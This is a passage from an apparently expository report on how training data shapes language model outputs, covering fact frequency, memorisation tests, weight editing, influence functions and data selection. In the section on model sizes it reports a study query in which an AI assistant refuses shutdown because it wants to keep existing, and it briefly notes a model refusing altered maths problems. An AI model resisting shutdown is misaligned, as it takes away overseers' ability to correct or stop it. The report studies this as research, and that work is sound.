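A simpler approach is to count the documents from which a model could have learned a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, rose from 25 per cent on trivia questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55 per cent on those with about 10,000.

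Human accuracy on another set of questions was highest for the rarest facts, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. The counts are rough, since only a third of the documents in a manual check contained enough information to answer the question. To test whether the documents mattered, the researchers removed those relevant to a sample of questions and retrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. The removed documents made up about 30 per cent of the C4 web collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on the others because the original model had rarely answered them correctly either.

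Newer models show the same pattern. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) repeated the counts for ten models with known training data, including OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Every model was more accurate on entities that appeared more often in its training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, another open model, was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in more than 50 training documents as when it appeared in one to five.

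For most leading models, nobody outside the companies can count the training documents. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, used the number of academic works on a topic as a substitute. They asked 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for ten references on each of 24 topics, and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher for topics with more works. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. This is weaker evidence than a count of training documents, partly because a model has far fewer papers to name on a topic with 32 works.

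### Common numbers and familiar names

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for a similar effect in arithmetic. They gave GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, two examples and then asked it to add or multiply small numbers. They compared its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the most common tenth in the pretraining data with its accuracy on problems whose first number was among the least common tenth.

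| Task | Overall accuracy (%) | Gap between common and rare numbers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 |

The researchers argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about as well with 23 as with 24. GPT-J's accuracy on those two numbers differed by more than 20 points, although even the rare numbers in the test appeared millions of times in its training data. But common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 23 with almost any method. The gap nearly disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end.

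Newer models make few errors in simple sums, which leaves less room for such a gap. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, got at least 98.5 per cent of simple additions and subtractions right. The large gap for GPT-J may therefore have arisen because the model had only partly learned arithmetic.

Frequency can also affect an answer when the model isn't recalling a fact. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained models of 163 million parameters on web text mixed with a small share of correct comparisons. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Later they favoured a country for its position in the question, either first or last. The models learned to choose the right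 country when comparisons made up at least 0.1 per cent of the text, but not when they made up 0.01 per cent.

The researchers then selected web text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The early preference for common names became much weaker. This is good evidence that word frequency caused the preference, although the selection also changed the topics in the text. OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar preference early in its training. Frequency best explained its choices in 15 of 18 tests, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more common name was usually wrong.

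Some of the link between frequency and accuracy may therefore come from a preference for familiar names. This preference should matter most when a question names the possible answers. It is less likely to explain the results of Kandpal and colleagues, whose models had to produce the answers themselves and whose retraining experiment showed that the relevant documents mattered.

### Familiar problems with new details

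Word counts can't show whether a model works out a particular answer or remembers it. A more direct test is to change a problem's details so that a remembered answer would be wrong. GSM-Symbolic, by Iman Mirzadeh and others, does this by putting new names and numbers into 100 templates for school word problems.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions on each. They then made ten versions of each text with invented people, places, dates and numbers, keeping the details consistent so that events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals. The models received the text with each question and needed no outside knowledge.

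All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions when the invented details changed the answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of them.

| Type of question | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | −1.4 | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| Dates and durations | −15.6 | −3.7 | −4.8 |
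| Other reasoning | −7.4 | −15.7 | −11.3 |
| All reasoning | −8.1 | −7.8 | −7.0 |
| Finding a stated fact | −9.3 | −6.0 | −7.0 |

The models rarely kept giving the real answers after the details changed, which is evidence against the idea that they had been recalling those answers instead of reasoning. These three models also lost about as much accuracy when they only had to find a fact stated in the text as when they had to reason. Unfamiliar names may make a text harder to read, whatever the question. Accuracy fell less on arithmetic than on other reasoning, as one would expect if models solve arithmetic by a general method, but the results for individual question types are uncertain.

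Changing only the name in a question can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model for David Guetta's occupation, and it correctly answered that he is a DJ. When they used his pseudonym Jack Back, it answered "actor". In a preliminary test, the model got one version right and the other wrong in 23.7 per cent of pairs of questions that differed only in the name. Abbreviations and alternative names caused more changes than spelling variants did.

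Accuracy also tended to rise with the total number of times an entity appeared under any name, even after the researchers controlled for how often the name in the question appeared. The association was weak, with partial correlations of 0.06 to 0.15, but it suggests that text using one name helps a little with questions that use another, and so that the model doesn't store an entirely separate set of facts for each name.

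### Why a drop in accuracy is not proof

A drop in accuracy after a problem is altered suggests that the model relied on something specific to the original, but there are other explanations. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, point out that a model that fails when the numbers change may have reasoned correctly but miscalculated. They therefore kept the numbers and answers of problems from the AIME mathematics competition and changed only the text, using 13 methods such as reversing the word order or mixing in words from another problem. They told the models how to recover the original.

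Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 largely kept their accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered problems. The open-weight models lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average and failed completely on some alterations. But they also did worse on unaltered problems when they had to solve several others first in the same response. This suggests that long working can reduce accuracy by itself, and recovering scrambled text makes the working longer. The success of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 does not rule out memorisation either, because a model that recovers the original problem could still reproduce a memorised solution.

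The choice of which problems to alter can also create an apparent drop in scores. *Reveree* (2026) tested AI agents on security challenges that require working out what a program does. It renamed and reworded only the challenges that each model had already solved, so random variation could only lower the scores. For example, a model with an 80 per cent chance of solving each challenge would fall, on average, from 100 to 80 per cent on a second attempt at the challenges it had solved, even if they were unchanged.

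Models in that study still solved most of the same challenges after the rewording. On challenges from the picoCTF competition, success rates changed by at most 5 points, yet models could recall some of the answers from the descriptions alone. A model may therefore have memorised answers even if rewording lowers its success rate only slightly. It may associate some stored solutions with the content of a challenge rather than with its name or wording.

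None of these tests can show how many documents a model relied on. For example, the Apollo programme appears in many texts, so a model that does better on the real version than on an altered one may be drawing a little on each of thousands of them.

### Removing weights that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the parts of a model used to recite particular passages from the parts used for many kinds of text. When a model has memorised a passage, small changes to certain weights can spoil the exact wording, so the loss on that passage curves sharply in the directions of those changes. These directions differ between passages, so the loss averaged over a large amount of text looks nearly flat along them. The averaged loss remains curved along directions that many inputs share.

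The researchers used this difference to edit OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and estimated the average curvature with K-FAC, the method on which EK-FAC is based.
2. They split each weight matrix into components, each linking one direction in the layer's inputs to one direction in its outputs. K-FAC gives every direction a value, and a component's curvature is the product of its two values.
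3. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Suppose the two input directions have values of 3 and 1, and the two output directions have values of 4 and 1. The four components then have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first alone makes up 60 per cent of the total, so the edit removes the other three.

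The edit changed three of the model's 32 layers. The table shows the range of results for each type of test, as a percentage of the original score.

| Task | Score retained (%) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Facts, with a source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Facts, from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could complete exactly from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. These drops are large partly because the researchers chose which layers to edit by testing how well the edit suppressed memorised passages, so the differences between the other tasks are more informative. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

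The results for facts agree with the word counts. Accuracy changed little on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 per cent on the chief executives of companies. The ranking from common to rare is approximate because it is based on how models represent each type of fact. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.82 between these representations and how often the two entities in a fact appear together. One possible explanation for the difference in accuracy is that a model stores a common fact in a way that survives the loss of some weights.

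### Whether fragile arithmetic is memorised

The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall. On one set of mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, but it stayed at about 26 per cent on computer science questions from the same test. The greater harm to mathematics seems to conflict with the conclusion of Ruis and colleagues that models solve arithmetic and slope questions by applying procedures learned from many related documents.

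One word problem suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly worked out that the cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model then added these to get 260. The edited one wrote the same correct steps and made a mistake only in the final addition, getting 220. This is a single example, and in other cases the edit changed more of the answer.

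Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for the damage to arithmetic, and don't claim to know which is right. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may use a small set of specialised weights to calculate precisely. *Modular Arithmetic* supports the second explanation, because it found that models, including the one Merullo and colleagues edited, process different digit positions along separate pathways. Such a method would work for many sums, but most text contains no sums, so the weights used for the method could have low average curvature, and the edit would then remove them.

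Arithmetic may also be fragile because it requires precision. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that many models, though not the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, represent numbers in a regular wave-like pattern. Deviations from this pattern explain some of their arithmetic errors, and correcting the deviations improved accuracy. Damage to the weights could similarly turn a nearly correct calculation into a wrong digit, whereas a yes-or-no logical question may tolerate more error.

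The edit tests whether an answer depends on weights that most text doesn't use, while influence estimates measure how much each training document contributed to it. Thousands of exercises could each contribute a little to a skill that the model uses only for arithmetic. Influence would then be spread across many documents, but an edit would still easily damage the skill.

The methods are also not fully independent, because both rely on K-FAC's estimate of curvature. EK-FAC gives the most weight to the kind of low-curvature directions that the edit removes. A test that separated choosing the steps from calculating the results would be more informative, but Ruis and colleagues scored each worked solution as a whole.

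## How smaller and larger models differ

In larger language models, the documents that most influence an answer tend to share fewer words with it and resemble it more in subject or method. The most influential documents also seem to differ from one model to another, but a dataset that helps a small model usually helps a larger one too. These last two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the first is about single documents and the second is about whole datasets.

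### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a person asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short runs of words with the query but had little or nothing else to do with it. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Both are about wanting to survive,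 though they share little wording with the query.

A maths word problem produced a similar contrast. In the problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sells altogether. Excluding sequences that only repeated words, the smallest model's top sequence was a legal document about the clips that secure a lift. The largest model's top sequence was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and its second was a calculation of the average number of friends in a small group.

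The table gives four more examples, with the influence of each sequence in brackets.

| Completion | Sequence for the 810-million model | Sequence for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against letting an AI trade harm for helpfulness | A comment about parody containing the phrase "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | A discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals (0.126) |
| A spoof account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback (2.570) | A satire about Brexit (0.096) |
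| The rest of a binary search program with obscure variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C (0.149) | A binary search program in another language (0.015) |
| "the Consumer Price Index", as a measure of inflation | An economics text that states the answer (0.122) | Economics notes that state the answer (0.055) |

The researchers chose some of these examples to illustrate the contrast. For instance, the binary search program ranked third, and the smallest model's top 100 sequences for that query also included real code. The Bieber query is stronger evidence because the difference held across the top 50 sequences for each model. All of the smallest model's sequences contained words from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's sequences contained political satire, fake news and parodies.

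The last row shows no such change. At every model size, the top 100 sequences often contained the answers to simple factual queries, and they contained passages nearly identical to the famous quotations.

Using the larger assistant's completions for every model makes the comparison cleaner, but the 810-million-parameter model might not have produced some of these answers itself. If it can't solve the word problem, it has no solution method to trace, and its gradients may reflect only shared words. The results therefore don't show that a small model depends on shared words for the answers it can give.

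### Influence across languages

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether English text influences answers in other languages. For each model, they took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for a factual query about water. They translated both queries into Korean and Turkish, then measured the influence of the same English sequences on the translations. This influence was close to zero for the smallest model and rose gradually with model size.

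A sequence that matters only because it repeats the query's English words can't have much influence on a Korean version of the query, so this result supports the shift from words to themes, though it rests on only two queries. Ruis and colleagues found fewer answers in other languages for their larger model, but they draw no conclusion from this because their keyword search probably missed most such documents.

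### Facts and grammar

Larger models draw more on text that states the answer when they complete factual prompts. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which got 16.3, 28.0 and 32.4 per cent of the full set of facts right. The sentences that TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact for larger models, and became more likely to do so as each model trained. But many influential passages did not state the fact, even for the largest model.

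This need not conflict with the move towards abstractly related text, because in both studies the larger models depended less on incidental overlap and more on text that contained what the answer required. A word problem requires a method, which can appear in text about almost anything, whereas a fact usually has to come from text that states it. A model that hasn't learned the fact can only guess from names and common answers. Chang and colleagues traced the correct answer even when a model got the fact wrong, so part of the change with size may arise because the larger models knew more of the facts.

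A single model can also use both text that states the answer and text that only discusses related topics when it answers one query. When Grosse and colleagues measured influence through only the middle layers of their largest model, the most influential training sequence for a query about inflation discussed several economic indicators but never named the Consumer Price Index. The top sequences for the lower and upper layers both named it. Across all layers, influence was concentrated in the upper layers for simple factual completions and in the middle layers for mathematics and programming.

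For at least one grammatical construction, the evidence suggests that models trained on more text draw more on indirect support from related constructions. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, using a larger model design for the bigger training sets. In models trained on less text, the top-ranked sentences for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" were more likely to contain one. In models trained on more text, related constructions made up more of the ranking. The amount of text made little difference for the other three properties.

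The smallest model, however, had barely learned to use reflexive pronouns. It chose the right sentence 58.1 per cent of the time, and a model trained without the reflexive sentences did slightly better. Those sentences may therefore have ranked highly because of matching words more than anything the model had learned about grammar, as in the smallest model's results for the shutdown query.

### The same prompts on two models

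Ruis and colleagues gave 36 prompts, 20 of them about slopes, to both of their models. For each prompt, they correlated the influence of the 5 million documents on one model's answer with their influence on the other's. The average correlation was 0.02 across all 36 prompts and 0.03 across the slope prompts. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in exactly the same words. All the others were below 0.11.

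Even different slope questions correlated more strongly within a single model (0.32 on average for the smaller one) than the same question did between the two models. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relies on very different pretraining data from the smaller one, and they link this to the shift towards abstractly related text.

Size may not be the cause, though. The models usually worded their answers differently, and there was no second 7-billion-parameter model for measuring how much scores vary between training runs. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, rankings of individual blocks of text were almost uncorrelated even between runs of the same kind of model. The larger model's rankings also contained more documents that seemed irrelevant, and this noise would lower the correlation.

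The two models agreed on some of the most relevant documents. Of the 20 documents with a formula or code for slopes, 18 ranked near the top for one model and eight for the other, so at least six must have ranked near the top for both. The rankings, unlike the correlations, were corrected for gradient size, which may have removed some of the noise.

It is also unclear whether single documents matter more or less as models grow. In every row of the table above, the example for the largest model had less influence than the one for the smallest. Ruis and colleagues instead found greater influence per nat on their larger model, even for the shared prompts, and they suggest that larger models learn more from each document. But they divided influence by nats, which Grosse and colleagues did not do, and this raises the scores of a model that is more certain of its answers.

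### Why whole datasets give more consistent results

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) found much closer agreement between model sizes. The researchers trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four produced by data selection methods. They then measured each model's loss on six sets of test text and compared how loss varied across the training datasets at different model sizes.

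Datasets that gave a 57-million-parameter model a lower loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, although training the smaller model took 175 times less compute. This could hold even on tests where the smaller model's accuracy was no better than guessing. Results from a 40-million-parameter model were poor predictors of results at larger scale on TriviaQA, which tests trivia knowledge, and SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension. Agreement on individual test items was also weaker for SQuAD than for HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings.

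These results and the near-zero correlation can both be right. Suppose that a document's score has two parts: one that depends on the kind of document and is the same for both models, and one that is random and unrelated between them. If the shared part accounts for 2 per cent of the variance, scores for single documents will have a correlation of 0.02. Averaging over 1,000 documents of one kind divides the random variance by 1,000, so the correlation between the averages is

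0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98/1,000) ≈ 0.95

The example shows how two models can have different scores for nearly every document even though the same kinds of text help both, but real scores won't divide so neatly. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It studied which kinds of data contribute most at different stages of training, and its main findings were broadly consistent across model sizes, starting parameters and data orders.

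Khaddaj and colleagues retrained their models, whereas Ruis and colleagues estimated influence from models that were already trained. Khaddaj and colleagues did test estimates for individual training examples, but only on image classifiers. They used scores from smaller networks to predict how the largest network's losses would vary when they retrained it on random subsets of the data. On the ImageNet photographs, the predictions correlated weakly with the actual losses, but the correlation fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller.

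Language models of different sizes can also agree substantially on which individual training examples are most influential. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC to rank about 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 shared 41.5 per cent of their 1,600 most helpful examples and 49.5 per cent of their 1,600 most harmful ones. Two random selections of that size would share about 2.5 per cent.

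Ruis and colleagues also used EK-FAC, so the estimation method alone can't explain why they found so little agreement. Luo and colleagues combined 300 queries into one score, which averages out some of the noise, and used the same target answers for both models. They also studied fine-tuning, where the dataset is far smaller. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

### Using a small model to judge data for a large one

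A small model is a reasonable guide to which datasets or kinds of text will help a larger one, but a doubtful guide to which pretraining documents influenced a particular answer from the larger model. It is least reliable for facts and skills it hasn't learned. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select training data for a 760-million-parameter model, which then did better on two tests than when it was trained on randomly selected data. The benefit began to shrink once training the small model took about a quarter as much compute as training the large one. In *BLISS* (2025), a 31-million-parameter model chose useful data for a 410-million-parameter model.

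*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared rankings of training data mixtures obtained from small and large models. The correlation between the rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the parameters, and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. Some apparent differences between model sizes may therefore come from how researchers train the small model.

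Luo and colleagues tested whether a ranking of single examples carries over from one model to others. They took the examples that ranked highest or lowest for the 1-billion-parameter model, rewrote the answers in them, and fine-tuned three other models on the result. This generally had a larger effect on how often those models declined to answer than rewriting random examples did. Sometimes the 1-billion-parameter model's ranking worked even better than the fine-tuned model's own.

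Deleting the selected training examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, even when a model's own ranking was used to select them. A model's design can matter as well as its size. About 15 per cent of the examples ranked as most harmful for Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, were among the most helpful for the smaller OLMo 2 model.

The largest model found for this report with published influence scores for pretraining text has 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues studied it in 2023 and described it as far smaller than the leading models at the time. Recent work has mostly used smaller models. *STRIDE* (2026), for example, used four model sizes, the largest with 1.38 billion parameters, and at each size compared influence estimates with the effects of training on 256 subsets of the data. It is unknown whether the shift towards themes and methods continues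 in today's largest models.

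## Choosing and removing training data

For rare facts, single documents matter, and developers have to make sure that each fact appears in the training data. For common skills, influence is spread across many documents and one can usually replace another, so it is more useful to choose between kinds of text. Influence scores can guide both decisions, but choosing the highest-scoring documents has sometimes worked worse than choosing at random, because the scores don't account for overlap between documents. Overlap also helps explain why deleting a few top-ranked documents often changes little, while removing nearly everything about a subject can keep a model from learning it.

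### Covering facts and choosing kinds of text

Suppose a developer randomly selects a tenth of the available documents. A fact that appears in k documents then has a probability of 1 − 0.9^k of appearing at least once in the selection. This probability is 10 per cent for a fact in one document, 65 per cent for a fact in ten and 99.5 per cent for a fact in 50. A skill demonstrated in 10,000 exercises will not be lost, because about 1,000 of them will remain.

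When developers remove training data, models lose rare facts first, and text about other subjects can't fully replace what was removed. Including a fact once may not be enough for a model to learn it. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents were relevant to the question. A developer who wants a model to know a rare fact therefore has to include text about it and may have to repeat that text. Ranking individual documents is useful for rare facts, because the only report of an event matters far more than any other document for questions about that event.

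Ranking training examples by influence is of little use when the influence is spread across many examples. If 10,000 exercises each add 0.001 nats to an answer's log-probability, swapping one for another changes almost nothing, and noise in the scores will easily exceed the real differences. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they ranked single blocks of arithmetic text. The important decision is how much of the training set should be exercises, code or ordinary prose, and small models are more reliable for choosing those proportions than for choosing single documents.

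Learning a widely repeated fact falls between relying on specific examples and generalising from many documents. Removing one page that gives the height of Everest makes hardly any difference, but a model can't learn the height if no page gives it.

Strict selection also has a drawback, because a developer who keeps less text has to repeat it more often to fill the same training run. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, cite experiments on limited pools of web text with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In these experiments, unfiltered text overtook filtered text once the models had used up the filtered pool and were repeating it. Matlin and colleagues also warn against assuming that a document's past influence shows its future value. A document that helped a model acquire an ability may add little once the model has it, and a document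 with little influence so far may become useful once the model has learned what the document builds on.

### Selecting examples for a target task

Many recent selection methods start from LESS, which Mengzhou Xia and others published in 2024 for choosing fine-tuning data. It needs a large pool of candidate examples and a small set of examples from the target task. The usual procedure has six steps:

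1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a small random part of the pool.
2. Compute the gradient of every candidate and every target example, and compress them by random projection.
3. Average the target gradients into a single target direction.
4. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target direction.
5. Keep the highest-scoring candidates, for instance the top 5 per cent.
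6. Go back to the original model and fine-tune it on the selection.

A high score means a small training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on the target task. *PRISM* (2026) changes step 3 by weighting target examples according to how strongly the model already prefers the desired response, instead of weighting them equally.

DsDm, which Logan Engstrom and others also published in 2024, selects pretraining data using datamodels, which predict a model's loss from the list of documents in its training set. The most direct way to build a datamodel is to train many models on random subsets of the data and see which documents tend to go with a lower loss. DsDm picks the training set with the lowest predicted loss on the target tasks. Because the prediction is a sum with one term per document, this again means taking the documents with the best individual scores.

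An alternative that takes less compute is to choose documents that resemble the target text. According to Matlin and colleagues, this did not beat random selection or datamodels in experiments on web text with models of 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Resemblance to the target text is therefore a poor guide to a document's usefulness, at least for models of that size.

Calculating influence scores for a whole pretraining set takes a lot of compute, so a method called MATES trains a small proxy model to predict them. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) notes that the proxy's small capacity limits how accurate its predictions can be, and that relying too heavily on influence can make the selected data less diverse.

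Some newer methods don't use gradients. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) runs the target examples through an existing language model and records the few neurons in each layer with the most effect. It then ranks candidate documents by how closely their most influential neurons match those of the target examples. This beat random sampling by 4.9 per cent on average across six benchmarks, and the best earlier methods by 5.3 per cent on HellaSwag. With several target tasks at once, it beat two other methods by 1.1 and 4.1 per cent.

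These gains are modest, and selection by influence can also do worse than random selection. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 13,534 examples, 5 per cent of a pool of about 270,000. The model's average score on seven tests was 63.0 with random examples, 61.2 with examples selected by LESS, and 57.3 with the examples ranked highest by a standard influence function.

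### Why the best documents can make a poor set

An invented example shows how this can happen. Documents A and B teach the same fact. Each is worth 0.5 alone, but together they are worth only 0.55. Document C teaches another fact and is worth 0.4. A developer who can keep only two documents and picks those with the highest individual scores gets A and B, worth 0.55, when A and C would have been worth 0.9. Adding the scores for A and B also overestimates their combined value, predicting 1.0 instead of 0.55.

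Scoring documents by how much value is lost when each is removed creates the opposite problem. If the developer already has all three documents, removing A reduces the value by only 0.05, because the model can still learn the same fact from B. B also scores 0.05, and C scores 0.4. The top two are then C and either A or B, which is the best choice. But suppose there is also a document D, which contains a trivial fact worth 0.1. The top two are now C and D, worth 0.5 together, and the selection omits the most valuable fact because it appeared in two documents.

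Data Shapley averages a document's contribution over every possible order of adding the documents. A and B then score 0.275 each, well above D. But copies still divide the credit, so if ten copies of the fact were worth 0.6 altogether, each would score 0.06 and D would again score higher. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, showed that choosing data by these scores can be no better than choosing at random unless there are restrictions on how the value of a set depends on its members. The scores do select the best set when a set's value rises with the sum of its members' individual values, but this condition fails when documents overlap.

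In a talk on joint work, *When do Score-based Data Valuation Methods Work and Why?*, Patel (2026) explained that, because of duplicates, choosing documents by Shapley-style scores or removal scores cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible value. This is true even when documents never do harm and each adds less as the set grows.

An alternative is greedy selection, which picks the best document, rescores the rest given that choice, and repeats. In the example, B's value drops to 0.05 once A is in the set, so C comes next. Greedy selection can also fail when documents have little value separately but more together. For example, one page might name a film's director and another might give the director's birthplace. Neither page alone answers where the film's director was born, so greedy selection may never pick either. Patel's analysis supports the common practice of removing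 near-duplicates, and suggests ensuring that the selection covers the range of the data before applying scores.

How much the selection method affects coverage depends on the data. In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026), the ten examples with the highest Shapley scores covered 6.0 of the ten kinds of example in the pool. Ranking by another common score covered 6.7, and greedy selection covered 9.7. Ranking by either score therefore covered about as many kinds as random selection would, since ten random draws from ten equally common kinds cover 10 × (1 − 0.9^10), or about 6.5, on average.

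Overlap has the reverse effect on removal. Taking away A costs 0.05 and taking away B costs 0.05, but taking away both costs 0.55, more than five times the sum. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, call this amplification and worked out its size for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. If the data contains c identical copies of a point, the effect of removing them all, divided by the effect of removing one, is

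c × (1 − h) / (1 − c × h)

where h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. With a leverage of 0.3, removing two copies has 3.5 times the effect of removing one, and removing three has 21 times the effect. A cluster of similar points can therefore matter more than any other group of the same size even if none of its members ranks near the top.

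Hu and colleagues also found cases of cancellation, where removing two training points with high influence scores changes the prediction less than removing one of them. Rescoring the remaining points after each removal solved part of the problem in regression, classifiers and small neural networks. For a language model, this would mean re-estimating influence after each removal, ideally after retraining the model.

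### Scores that allow for overlap

Heo and colleagues found a way to account for overlap with less computation. An ordinary influence function treats the loss on the target task as a straight line, so it counts a second copy of an example as helping as much as the first. Their method also uses the curvature of that loss. Suppose the model has one parameter, which is 1 unit from its best value, and the target loss is half the square of that distance, or 0.5. Each of two identical examples would move the parameter 0.5 units towards its best value. Under the straight-line estimate, each lowers the loss by 0.5, so both together would lower it by 1.0, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and can't be negative. In fact, the first lowers it by 0.375, to 0.125, and the second removes the remaining 0.125.

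For a model with many parameters, let S be the examples chosen so far, f the target loss and N the size of the original training set. The estimated change in f from adding a further example z is

−(1/N) ∇fᵀu_z + (1/N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_z + (1/(2N²)) u_zᵀ H_f u_z

Here u_z is the gradient of z multiplied by the inverse Hessian of the training loss, u_S is the sum of the same quantity over the examples in S, and H_f is the Hessian of the target loss. The first term is the ordinary influence score. The middle term is large and positive when z would move the model much as the examples already in S do, and the last term depends only on z. At each step, the method adds the example with the lowest total. The method still assumes that every copy moves the parameters equally far, so it corrects for only part of the overlap.

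The researchers first tested the corrected method on small image classifiers, using small training sets chosen from 5,000 handwritten digits. Selection by ordinary influence scores concentrated on a few digits, and the resulting classifiers were worse than those trained on random images. The corrected method chose as varied a set as random selection did, and the classifiers were better at every size tested.

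The table shows results from the Llama experiment. GSM8K consists of simple word problems, and AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions. The last column is the average over these two tests and five others.

| How the examples were chosen | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 63.0 |
| Ordinary influence scores | 19.4 | 20.6 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 61.2 |
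| Similar internal states (RDS+) | 58.4 | 24.7 | 61.1 |
| Similar text embeddings (NV-Embed) | 58.0 | 8.4 | 61.8 |
| Influence with the correction for overlap | 52.7 | 30.9 | 66.9 |

The corrected method was the only one to beat random selection on average, and it did so on all seven tests. It differs from the method in the second row only by the correction, so the gap of almost 10 points between them is good evidence that overlap was the main problem with the ordinary scores.

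The evidence against LESS is not as clear. It did better than random selection on four of the seven tests, and without AQuA its average would have been slightly higher than random selection's. Its AQuA score was below 9 per cent, which is worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, rather than lost the ability to do algebra. On GSM8K, the two methods that choose similar text did best. Heo and colleagues suspect this is because the problems are so alike that finding close matches is enough.

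These comparisons don't settle whether influence scores are worth computing. Matlin and colleagues argue that a fair test must count the computation used for scoring and give simpler methods the same extra amount to use on more text or on trying other mixtures. They also think the lasting benefit would come from learning which properties make documents useful, since a ranking applies only to the run it came from. They say their argument would fail if selection rules based on those properties did not beat simple classifiers on new data with the same total computation.

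### Teaching procedures instead of covering cases

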